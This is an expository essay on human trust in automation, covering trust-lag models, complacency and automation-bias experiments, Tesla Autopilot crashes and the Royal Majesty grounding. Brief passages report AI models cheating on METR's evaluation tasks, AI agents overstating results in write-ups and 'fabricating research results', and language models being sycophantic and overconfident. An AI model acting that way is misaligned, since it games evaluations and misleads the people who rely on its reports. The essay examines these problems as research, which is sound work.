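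Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, modelled this trial by trial. On each trial, a fraction s of the new trust value comes from the operator's current belief about capability, and the rest from the old trust value. They report that s = 0.5 fitted the 1992 data well. At that rate, an operator who always knew the true capability would adjust much faster than in the illustration, and trust would fall to about 0.61 within five trials. Trust's inertia alone therefore poorly explains overtrust that lasts for months.

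Operators rarely know the true capability, and in this model their belief about it also lags. A second parameter represents how well the display conveys what the automation is doing. Gao and Lee fitted the model to an experiment in which 24 people ran a simulated orange juice plant. Some heard continuous sound that reflected the state of the plant, while others heard meaningless noise. The best fit implied that belief closed half of its distance from the true capability on each trial with the informative sound, but only a tenth with the noise. If capability drops from 0.95 to 0.60 in the noise condition, ignoring random fluctuations, trust is still at about 0.74 after 10 trials. This is close to the value in the illustration, so a lag of that length is realistic when the display is uninformative.

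In the model, when an operator cannot observe a system's capability at all, their belief about it drifts back towards their initial belief. Someone whose first impression came from a sales brochure would drift back towards the brochure's claims.

The model accounted for 74 to 79 per cent of the variance in how people used the automation under four conditions. Gao and Lee chose several of its parameters to fit the same data, so this is stronger evidence that such a loop can reproduce the behaviour than that it can predict new behaviour. They found that people spent nearly all of a four-minute trial in one mode or the other. To reproduce this, the model has the operator change modes only when the difference between trust and self-confidence passes a threshold. If so, trust could decline for some time before an observer saw the operator's behaviour change.

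### Faults that nobody notices

A lag in trust eventually ends if the user sees the system's failures, but missed failures can produce overtrust that never corrects itself. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong, but the user notices only one wrong answer in five. The user sees 20 failures, so a system that is right 90 per cent of the time looks 98 per cent reliable. The user's trust will stay near 98 per cent however long they work with the system.

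Unnoticed failures also make it harder to tell a good system from a bad one. If the failure rate doubles from 10 to 20 per cent and the user still notices a fifth of the failures, the system appears 96 per cent reliable. Capability has dropped by 10 points but apparent reliability by only 2, so overtrust has grown from 8 points to 16. In Lee and See's figure, the line of trust against capability would be both too high and too flat.

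Users overestimate a system's reliability when they count unchecked answers as right. If a system gets 10 per cent of 1,000 answers wrong, a user who thoroughly checks 200 of them, chosen at random, would expect to find 20 errors. Counting the other 800 answers as right makes the failure rate appear to be 2 per cent.

Trust makes this worse if it also reduces checking. In the last of the pasteurisation experiments, Lee found that operators monitored automation more often when they distrusted it. Lee and See infer that people may monitor a highly trusted system less, so that trust continues to grow despite occasional faults. In the example, if trust at 98 per cent led the user to relax and notice only one failure in ten, the system would seem 99 per cent reliable. Experiments on complacency provide the evidence on how much monitoring declines, and part of the decline may be a sensible use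 of limited time.

Even when people notice a fault, they may lose little trust in the system if the fault does no harm. Yang and colleagues had 75 people identify pictures they had seen earlier, with advice from an automated aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. When the aid was wrong, trust fell less if the participant ignored the advice and answered correctly than if the participant's final answer was also wrong. A lookout who has caught several of a camera system's mistakes in time could therefore trust the system too much, even though those catches are evidence of its mistakes as well as of the lookout's skill.

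Uncounted faults can greatly distort a measurement of what a system can do. METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator of AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The model sometimes cheated. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if the cheating attempts counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes, though the tasks cannot reliably measure a time horizon that long. METR checked for cheating but was still unsure how far to trust any of its figures for this model. A user who judged the same work by whether it seemed finished would have been much more impressed with the model.

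### Cues that have little to do with capability

People judge a machine partly by the performance they have seen, but they also respond to features that reveal little about how well it works. In studies of target detection cited by Lee and See, more realistic images made people trust and rely on the automated cues more. Pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. A formal photograph of the author made an online research article seem more trustworthy, while an informal one made it seem less so.

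How often an automated aid raises an alarm can also matter more to trust than whether it is right. In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton found that participants paid attention to an aid's alarm rate rather than to the rest of its behaviour. They attribute this partly to the experiment's simple rewards and the lack of an explicit penalty for trusting the aid, so people with more at stake might behave differently.

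Human-like features can lead people to judge a machine as they would a person. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reviews research in which people applied gender stereotypes to computers with male or female voices. People also preferred robots that fitted the stereotype for the job, such as an extroverted medical robot and an introverted security robot. Lee and See warned in 2004 that a computer designed as a conversational partner might lead people to attribute human characteristics to it and so form false expectations. A person who explains a subject fluently usually knows something about it, but a listener cannot safely assume the same of a machine.

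### Fluent and confident language models

Language models combine several of these cues. Ibrahim and colleagues list a conversational manner, assertive phrasing, expert-style citations and orderly structure, and sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. A model can present invented facts as fluently as true ones, so readers can't tell them apart by style. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations that a model had made up. A citation from a human colleague would have been a fairly good sign that the case existed, since the colleague would normally have found it somewhere.

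A model's stated confidence may not help users correct for its confident tone, because it can be inflated too. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' stated confidence averaged 88 per cent, while 79 per cent of their answers were right. Users who believed those statements would overestimate the models' accuracy by an average of 9 percentage points. Stated confidence also varied less with the difficulty of the question than accuracy did, so it tends to be most inflated on hard questions, where users most need a warning. The paper suggests that training may contribute to this overconfidence. Developers adjust models using people's ratings of their answers, and if people prefer answers that sound sure, this may train the models to sound sure.

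A model's stated confidence can also change without any change in its accuracy. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) told three models, all now old, to answer as an expert, as a layman, or as a person of a particular race, gender or age. The models' stated confidence shifted in line with stereotypes, but their accuracy stayed the same. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models gave an answer higher confidence when researchers presented it as the model's own rather than the user's. This makes asking a model whether it is sure a less reliable way to check its answer.

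Most of this research measures models rather than their users, so it shows that a model's confidence is an unreliable cue but not how strongly users respond to it. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) studied users and found that they rely too much on such models, both in English and in other languages.

Overconfidence matters more when a model also reports on its own work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which AI agents tried to invent a technique for training AI models that would match one from a recent paper by human researchers. The models had never seen the technique. The agents ran experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best result achieved only 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and their write-ups overstated what they had achieved.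 OpenAI has acknowledged a related problem in its documentation for GPT-5.6, which R&D World quotes as describing cases of the model "fabricating research results".

Someone who hands a long task to an agent often sees little of the work except the agent's report. In Lee and See's model, the operator learns about the automation through a display. Here the report is the display, and the agent writes it. If the agent confidently reports a failure as a success and the user doesn't rerun the experiments, the user remembers a success. The failure then raises the user's trust when it should have lowered it, which is worse than a failure the user never heard about.

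### When one error is enough

There is also good evidence that people lose trust in machines. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described what they called algorithm aversion. People who had seen an algorithm make forecasts, including mistaken ones, became less willing to choose it over a human forecaster, even when they had seen it do better than the human. A single conspicuous error can lead someone to give up a system that would have served them well. The lookout in the fog example would likewise be worse off abandoning the camera system altogether.

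Participants studied by Yang and colleagues lost more trust when an automated aid failed than they gained when it succeeded. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect aids, perhaps because they expect automation to be perfect and so give each error too much weight. It describes an experiment in which participants used a system that was right 75 per cent of the time, after researchers had told them it was right 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time. Those told 60 or 75 per cent underestimated the system's reliability, while those told 90 per cent gave more accurate estimates.

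These results can be reconciled, because much depends on whether people see the errors. In the picture experiment, participants learned after every trial whether their final answer was right, and with only two pictures to choose from, they could always work out whether the aid had been wrong. At work, an error may go unnoticed for months, or forever. People can therefore react strongly to each error they see and still trust a machine too much, because they see so few. Laboratory experiments with immediate feedback probably overstate how common distrust is in jobs without such feedback.

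The kind of error also affects trust. Zhang and colleagues note that failing an easy task damages trust more than failing a difficult one, because the failure is more noticeable. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable effects reduced trust more than a large but constant one, and that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault in advance. People may therefore lose too much trust in the mathematical ability of an AI model that proves a theorem and then miscounts some mugs.

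Whether people can see a machine improve after an error depends on the type of machine. Someone who stops believing a radar display can still see it and notice if it improves, but someone who takes over from an automatic pump controller can't see how the controller would have done. Lee and See think this may be why trust in such a controller does not fully recover after its reliability improves. Distrust, like overtrust, can therefore persist because people lack new information.

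The effect of early reliability on later trust is less clear. One study that Lee and See cite found that trust held up better when reliability began high and then declined than when it began low and improved. In another, which Zhang and colleagues describe, people with high expectations of the automation responded more to changes in its reliability. Early success may help a machine keep its users' trust, but it may also make them react more strongly to the first failure, and the two studies don't show which effect is stronger.

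The same person can show both patterns with the same machine. A doctor who asks a language model about medicine will spot some of its mistakes and may become quite dismissive of it. If the doctor then asks about tax law, the answer will be just as fluent, but the doctor will be much less able to spot its mistakes. Similarly, the drivers with the navigation aid lost more trust after errors in a city they knew. Overtrust is therefore most likely when people know too little about a subject to check the answers.

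## Missed failures: why trusted systems are checked less

People who know enough to spot a machine's mistakes can still miss them if they aren't looking. Complacency means checking an automated system less often than the situation calls for, and so missing its failures. The usual explanation is that after a system has worked well for a while, the person watching it turns to other tasks and isn't looking when it fails. For example, a harbour lookout might catch up on paperwork while a camera system logs the ships.

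### The flight simulator

The classic evidence comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people took part in two experiments with a simple flight simulation, over four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, they used a joystick to keep a target centred and pumped fuel between tanks, while the computer watched a set of gauges and corrected faults. Participants also had to catch any faults the computer missed.

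*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment of this design in more detail, with 24 participants. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. When the computer caught one, a red light came on and the computer fixed the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted and press a key. For half of the participants, the computer caught a constant number of faults, either 14 or 9 out of every 16. For the other half, it switched between 14 and 9 every ten minutes. The researchers told everybody to concentrate on the manual tasks but also to supervise the computer, which they said was not completely reliable.

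In the first ten minutes the two groups did not differ significantly. After that, the group whose automation varied in reliability detected more of the computer's failures in every period, and from about the fortieth minute they caught over 80 per cent. The detection rate of the group with constant reliability stayed low. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still did not catch up with the other group. In a similar experiment by Singh, cited by Lee and See, people using automation with constant reliability caught about 36 per cent of the failures, assuming equal numbers of high and low scorers on the experiment's complacency questionnaire.

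People did not monitor the constant computer significantly better when it missed seven faults in 16 than when it missed two. If people stop checking because a machine has earned their trust, we would expect them to check more when it misses almost half of all faults. The varying computer caught 72 per cent on average, between the two constant ones, yet the people using it were far more alert. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that people form a fixed opinion of a device when they first use it, and that unchanging experience then reinforces that opinion. But there were probably only about six people at each constant level, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of reliability. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) cites later work in which people did detect more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer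 than when they did the whole task by hand.

### One task or several

When participants only had to watch the gauges, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability was constant. Richard Thackray and Mark Touchstone had found something similar in 1989. Their participants watched a simulated air traffic display for two hours. Some had a computer aid that pointed out conflicts between aircraft and failed twice. They responded more slowly to the aid's first failure than participants without it, but overall they detected conflicts about as well.

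Competing tasks therefore seem necessary for trust to lead to missed failures, at least over periods of this length. Watching is still hard for someone with nothing else to do. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective visual attention came from studies of people with a single task, but it concerns fatigue and boredom, which can make someone miss a signal even on a machine they don't trust.

A 1994 follow-up found the same effect in experienced pilots, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that it occurs in experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. Practice at doing the task manually may help, however, since Parasuraman and Mouloua (1996) found that ten minutes of manual control improved detection afterwards. Bhana (2010), in *Trust but Verify*, reports that experienced airline pilots have developed their own strategies against complacency.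 This is compatible with the experiments, because pilots who need such strategies are presumably still prone to complacency.

A more serious doubt is that the laboratory machines failed far more often than some real systems do. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, mention systems that fail once in ten million hours of use, whereas the flight simulator's automation failed at least twice every ten minutes. In 1996 Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman ran a more realistic test, in which the automation failed only once in a session. Many participants who had several tasks missed the failure, and they missed it more often when it came late in the session. Participants in the earlier experiments missed many failures even though they had dozens to learn from, and someone who works with a very reliable machine may never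 have seen one.

### People who score high on complacency

*Individual Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation* (Singh and colleagues, 1993) found that people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught more automation failures than the others (53.4 against 18.7 per cent). If complacency were a matter of personality, they would be expected to catch fewer. The evidence is weak, because the study had 24 participants and only some of them used constant automation, so each percentage may describe about half a dozen people. Among the high scorers, higher scores went with fewer detections (a correlation of −0.42), the reverse of the difference between the groups. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, describes a later study by Prinzel and colleagues in which 40 students took the same questionnaire and the high scorers were worse at monitoring. They may simply have been less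 attentive people, since they were also worse at a tracking task they did by hand, and questionnaire scores correlated strongly (0.71) with a measure of everyday lapses such as failing to notice signposts.

The questionnaire may be part of the problem. Most of its items are about how much people trust various machines, for instance whether they feel safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller, and none are about how often they would check one. Merritt and colleagues wrote ten new items and gave them to 475 people online. Attitudes to monitoring predicted how often people said they would check a machine in hypothetical situations, while attitudes to using automation to reduce workload did not. What people say they would do is weak evidence, but it makes sense that someone could think highly of machines and still habitually check them.

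### Perhaps they were right not to look

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, in *Attention and complacency* (2000), objected that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. A person with three tasks cannot watch everything all the time. It is sensible to check a gauge rarely if it rarely needs attention, and even someone who checks it exactly as often as they should will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it goes wrong.

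On this view, an operator is complacent if they check the system less often than an ideal operator would. The ideal rate, called the normative sampling rate, depends on how often faults occur, how much harm they do before someone notices, and how much other work each check interrupts. An operator who checks more often than this is too sceptical and wastes time. The detection rate alone can't distinguish a complacent operator from an ideal one.

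A simple model shows how large the difference can be. Suppose each look costs c in lost work, the automation misses λ faults an hour, and a fault does harm at a rate of k an hour until somebody finds it. An operator who looks every T hours pays c/T an hour for looking. Each fault waits T/2 on average, so the faults cost λkT/2 an hour. The total is smallest when

T = √(2c / λk)

If a system develops one fault an hour, and each hour that a fault goes undetected is as bad as the effort of 7,200 looks, the ideal operator looks once a minute. An experimenter who counted only the faults found within ten seconds would record a detection rate of one in six, and might well call this operator complacent. If faults were a hundred times rarer, the ideal operator would look every ten minutes and catch one in sixty within the time limit.

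I find no way around the logic of this objection, but the flight simulator results do offer a partial answer. -- 

Participants whose automation varied in reliability caught far more faults than those whose automation had constant reliability, and they did the tracking and fuel tasks just as well. This suggests that the constant-reliability group could also have monitored the automation more closely without doing worse on the other tasks. With only 24 participants, though, a small drop in performance would have been hard to detect. The researchers had also told everyone to concentrate on the manual tasks, without saying how much a missed fault mattered, so we can't calculate exactly how often participants should have checked the automation.

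*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to calculate the ideal pattern of looking for a flight simulation of this kind. Unlike in the simple model above, the best pattern was the same whatever the automation's reliability. When the researchers applied this standard to existing data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they should have. But these people became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient. They may instead have been slow to learn how to divide their attention.

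### Attention

In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey accept much of the objection. They describe complacency as a shift of attention from the automated task to the manual ones, and Merritt and colleagues note that they allow this shift may be rational when the automation is very reliable. They reserve the term for cases in which a person supervising an automated system checks it less often than some standard requires and performs worse as a result. Even a reasonable shift of attention can delay or prevent the discovery of a fault.

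Eye tracking gives evidence of this shift whether or not anyone misses a fault. Gouraud and colleagues cite several studies in which operators looked at the raw information less often with automation than when working by hand. In research that Merritt and colleagues review, operators who missed automation failures had looked less at the relevant part of the screen than those who caught them. These findings support the middle of the chain, but they don't show whether those operators looked too little, because an ideal operator would also look less at a machine that seldom fails.

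Two groups of researchers moved the automated task to the centre of the screen, where participants could hardly avoid seeing it, but participants still missed failures. People can apparently look at a gauge while thinking about something else.

People who stop monitoring an automated system don't always turn to other work. Gouraud and colleagues describe a simulator study by Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler in which pilots flew an approach to landing. When more of the flight was automated and the pilots didn't need to interact with the automation, they thought more about unrelated matters instead of planning the rest of the flight. It is harder to argue that attention went where it was most useful when someone was daydreaming. But people's minds can wander even if they don't believe the machine is infallible, and Gouraud and colleagues leave open whether complacency leads to mind wandering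 or mind wandering leads to complacency.

Incident reports also point to causes other than trust. Gawron describes an analysis by Debra Jones and Mica Endsley of 143 aviation incidents, in which failure to monitor was the major problem. The most frequent reason was distraction by another task, and over-reliance on automation was a separate category. Gawron's example of distraction is the 1972 crash of an Eastern Airlines jet near Miami. The crew were busy with a cockpit light and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the plane was descending. They were presumably relying on the autopilot to hold their altitude, so it is hard to separate distraction from over-reliance even in this case.

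### Partly automated cars

A partly automated car steers and controls its speed, while the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Moray and Inagaki's objection is much weaker here. At 110 kilometres an hour a car covers about 150 metres in five seconds, so a driver who looks up once a minute gives no protection. A missed fault can kill someone, and the competing task is often using a phone. Any sensible standard would require the driver to look at the road nearly all the time, however rarely the system fails.

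In driving simulators, people who monitor a partly automated car detect fewer hazards as the drive goes on, and they report that the work is demanding. In real cars, the automation also performs well for long stretches, which is the first step toward drivers trusting it, checking it less and missing its failures.

The best-documented crashes involve Tesla's Autopilot. In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Model S drove into the side of a lorry crossing the road, killing the car's driver. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and to the car driver's inattention, which it put down to overreliance on automation. It also criticised the design for letting the driver disengage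 for so long. Autopilot could operate on roads with crossing traffic, for which Tesla had not designed it, and it checked on the driver by measuring force on the steering wheel, which is a poor guide to whether someone is watching the road.

The 25 seconds are evidence of reliance, but inferring overtrust from them alone would be circular. A video the driver had posted a month earlier provides some separate evidence of what he believed. In it, he credited Autopilot with avoiding a collision with another truck.

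In March 2018, in Mountain View, California, Autopilot steered a Tesla Model X out of its lane and into a concrete barrier, killing the driver. The NTSB concluded that a game on his phone had probably distracted him, and again cited overreliance and Tesla's ineffective monitoring of drivers. But he had told his family that Autopilot had previously veered towards that same barrier. Either he still trusted the system as a whole despite knowing this, or he was not thinking about it at all. A better explanation of Autopilot's limits would probably not have helped him, but a car that detected he was looking at his phone might have.

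The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looked for a pattern across 956 Tesla crashes in an investigation it closed in April 2024. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. In 59 crashes, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of these for ten seconds or more.

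NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, which is very close to Lee and See's definition of overtrust. It said the gap arose because the system worked in many conditions and only weakly checked whether the driver was paying attention. The crash data are better evidence of inattention than of mistaken expectations, since a driver who didn't brake may have expected the car to brake or may not have seen the hazard. The crash counts are also not evidence that Autopilot made crashes more common, because inattentive people also crash ordinary cars. Tesla had already recalled more than two million vehicles in December 2023 to add warnings and controls. Crashes continued in cars with the new software, and NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate.

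In 2019 a man driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing a woman standing beside it and seriously injuring her companion. The driver testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had believed the car would brake for an obstacle. But his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. His trust might have been less misplaced a minute earlier, so this was also a failure of what Lee and See call temporal specificity. Tesla argued that the driver alone was responsible. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned him 67 per cent of the fault and Tesla 33 per cent, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it punitive damages. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026.

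In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading, and threatened to suspend the company's licence to sell cars in the state. Tesla stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its marketing there, and the department dropped the threat in February 2026.

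## Contradictory information disregarded: automation bias

Some people follow an automated system even when evidence that it is wrong is in front of them or a glance away. One example is the driver who reads the sign for the ferry and follows the navigation arrow anyway. A driver who is reaching for a phone, by contrast, can't see what the car is about to hit.

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka began to study this behaviour in the 1990s, mostly in aviation. *Automation Bias*, their 1998 paper with colleagues, defines the term as the errors that come from using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The heuristic, or rule of thumb, is roughly that there is a problem if the machine reports one, and no problem if it doesn't.

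An *omission error* is failing to act on a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a harbour's camera system misses a small tanker, and the lookout doesn't notice it either. A *commission error* is following a wrong output even though contradictory information is available, as when the system labels the tanker a trawler and the lookout logs a trawler without checking through binoculars.

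Omission errors are largely the same as the missed failures in the complacency experiments. Commission errors are more puzzling, because the machine has just drawn the person's attention to the thing it is wrong about.

### How evidence loses its effect

The lookout might log the tanker as a trawler for different reasons. They may never look at the ship. They may look but, expecting a trawler, fail to notice that the ship is a tanker. Or they may see plainly that it looks like a tanker but decide that the system is more likely to be right.

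A recording of eye movements, or of which readings a person called up, can show whether someone looked at a reading but not whether they took it in. To test that, a researcher can stop the task and ask what the reading was. People who looked but can't answer, or who give the value that would have agreed with the machine, did not take it in. People who report the reading correctly but still follow the machine must have given the machine more weight.

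Giving the machine more weight is sometimes right. Suppose tankers and trawlers are equally common, and the system and the lookout make their mistakes independently. In clear weather, as in the earlier example, the system is right 90 per cent of the time and the lookout 75 per cent. The probability that only the system is right is 0.90 × 0.25 = 0.225, and the probability that only the lookout is right is 0.10 × 0.75 = 0.075. The system is therefore right in three disagreements out of four, and the lookout should usually give way. In fog, if the system is right only 60 per cent of the time and the lookout still 75 per cent, these probabilities become 0.15 and 0.30, so the lookout is right in two disagreements out of three.

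Following an automated system despite contradictory information is a bias only if people give the system more weight than its record justifies. Experimenters can avoid having to judge how much weight is justified by making the other source of information perfectly accurate and telling participants so.

### The engine that was not on fire

Mosier and Skitka's best-known experiment put airline pilots in a flight simulator with a highly automated cockpit. In some events, the automation failed in a way the pilots could miss. In another, the warning system falsely reported an engine fire.

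Every pilot who received the false warning shut the engine down. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would not shut down an engine based on such a warning and would only reduce its power to idle. When they described their decisions afterwards, some remembered confirming cues that the simulator had never shown.

These false memories are evidence against the idea that the pilots noticed normal readings and overruled them, since they would then probably remember the readings as normal. They may have glanced at the instruments and seen what they expected, or never looked and formed the memory later. Either way, a person's account of what they checked is poor evidence, including in testimony after an accident.

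The experiment is limited because pilots in a simulator expect emergencies, and shutting down a simulated engine endangers nobody. Mosier and colleagues also varied whether pilots had to account for their performance, which made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of condition, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

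### Students with and without an aid

Measuring how much of the error comes from the automation requires a comparison group that works without it. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published such a comparison in 1999. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment of the same design in detail.

Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They kept a moving circle on target with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and responded when gauges went into the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong directive on another six.

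Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, so they noticed 59 per cent of them. Students without it missed only 0.18 and noticed 97 per cent. (Skitka's text gives 65 per cent instead of 59, which doesn't match the average.) Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or 65 per cent, even though a correct gauge or map was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of the wrong directives, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

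Yet the aid did more good than harm, as the breakdown of the average scores shows. The 6.0 in the third row follows from the published totals. Students without the aid had no wrong directives to follow, so these events apparently counted as correct for them.

| Events handled correctly | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
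| 6 events with a wrong directive | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

People using the aid got about 11 more events right where it worked and about 6 fewer right where it failed than people without it. However, their accuracy fell by about 51 percentage points on events where the aid failed, four times the gain of about 13 points on events where it worked. This aid was right on 88 per cent of events, but if people behaved the same way with one that was right on fewer than about 80 per cent, they would do worse than with no aid.

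These students' own estimates suggest that they didn't trust the aid too much. On average, they thought it had announced 81 per cent of events, when the true figure was 94, and they underestimated the accuracy of its directives by about as much. If these estimates can stand in for trust, automation bias doesn't require overtrust, because the average student was below Lee and See's diagonal and still followed most of the wrong directives.

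The differences between students are harder to interpret. Those who thought the aid had given more wrong directives followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). Skitka's text describes the opposite relationship, in which the students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but this doesn't match the labels in the table. The figures as labelled could mean that trust led students to follow wrong directives, but cause and effect could also run the other way. A student who checks the gauges and discovers that a directive is wrong will both resist it and count it as a mistake.

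Commission errors correlated more strongly (0.66) with agreeing that the aid "allowed me to off-load responsibility" for the tasks. People can hand over responsibility to an aid without thinking highly of it. The students had a joystick task that needed constant attention, and using the aid meant they could stop thinking about the gauges.

### Did they look at the gauges?

The flight experiment could not show whether the students ignored the gauges or saw them and believed the aid instead. Skitka tried to find out by presenting both sources in a written scenario. Seventy students imagined that they were flying a twin-engine plane when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended turning it off, but the gauges indicated that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to turn off in 18 versions of the scenario,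 which varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges and the distance to the nearest airport.

The students did not favour the computer overall, averaging 0.01 on a scale where +1 meant always following the computer and −1 always following the gauges. They should have favoured it if people discount evidence because it doesn't come from a computer. When the two sources differed in reliability, most students chose the more reliable one, and when they were equally reliable, neither had a significant advantage. The distance to the airport made no difference.

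The average obscured a split between students who tended to follow the computer and those who tended to follow the gauges. Skitka looked for a personality trait that would explain the split and found that more closed-minded students followed the computer slightly more often (a correlation of 0.26). The analysis included about a dozen traits, so one correlation this weak could easily be due to chance.

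Skitka concluded that commission errors happen because people don't check other sources before they act. This is probably right for many of the errors in the flight experiment, but the written test can't establish it. Nobody taking the test was busy, and the questions stated how reliable each source was, which real instruments seldom do. The test also ensured that everyone took in both readings, so it could not detect people who look at a gauge without absorbing what it shows.

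In other simulator experiments, some operators called up every reading they needed to discover that an aid's diagnosis was wrong, and followed the diagnosis anyway. At least some of them seem to have kept up their usual checks without paying attention to the results, although their behavior first looked like proof that they had discounted the evidence. Researchers have found signs of all three explanations, so determining what a given person did requires evidence about that person.

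This matters for oversight because the obvious record of a check, such as a log of opened screens, would look the same whether or not the operator understood the readings.

### The *Royal Majesty*

On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board when it ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts. The ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) reconstructs what happened.

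About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The GPS receiver then switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. This method doesn't account for wind and current pushing the ship sideways. The receiver gave a one-second series of chirps, and from then on its small screen showed "SOL", for an invalid satellite position, and "DR", for dead reckoning. The screen was in the chart room, behind the main console on the bridge.

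The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's makers had not programmed it to check for that mark. So the autopilot steered by the estimates as though they were satellite positions, and the electronic map showed the ship exactly on course. Meanwhile, the wind and sea pushed the ship west-southwest for more than a day.

The crew had procedures for checking the ship's position, but most depended on the same faulty source. The officers plotted the GPS receiver's coordinates on a paper chart every hour, as the master (the captain) required. An alarm was supposed to sound if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's dead reckoning, but both now used the same compass and speed readings, so they always agreed. The master often visited the bridge and looked at the chart and the electronic map, which also agreed because they shared a source.

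The ship also had Loran-C, a radio navigation system that uses stations on land and is independent of GPS. It showed the correct position when the ship ran aground. The second officer, who was on watch, testified that he treated Loran-C as a backup in case the GPS failed and did not use it to verify the GPS. The chief officer, who had the watch before him, said that he had compared the two at five and six o'clock and found them about a mile apart. This is difficult to believe, because the ship must have been many miles off course by that time. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

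The depth sounder was another independent source, but its alarm was set to go off at 0 metres of water under the keel instead of the usual 3. At the usual setting it might have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

The crew also received other evidence without having to look for it. At about 6.45 p.m. the chief officer saw an object on the radar and took it for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles to the west. He couldn't identify it by eye in the glare of the setting sun, but the GPS showed the ship on course, and the object had appeared when and where he expected the buoy. When the master asked about the buoy, the chief officer said that the ship had passed it and that he had seen it on radar. He didn't mention that he hadn't seen it by eye.

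At about 8.30 p.m. a lookout reported a yellow light to the second officer, and soon after, both lookouts reported several high red lights. The red lights, which ships in the lanes can't normally see, were on radio towers on Nantucket. The second officer acknowledged both reports and did nothing. He never saw the next buoy in the lanes, by eye or on radar, but told the master that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy". Shortly after ten o'clock a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead, a sign of shallows. The second officer acknowledged this too, and the ship sailed through it. About ten minutes later the ship swerved unexpectedly. The master ran to the bridge, switched on the second radar, and found Nantucket less than 10 miles away.

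Nobody consulted Loran-C properly or looked for the evidence it offered. The officers probably looked at the letters on the GPS receiver without taking them in. They all knew what the letters meant and testified that they had not seen them, although they had been reading coordinates off the same small screen every hour. The second officer noticed that the buoy was missing but explained it away. He also acknowledged the red lights, but it is unclear from his testimony what he thought they were.

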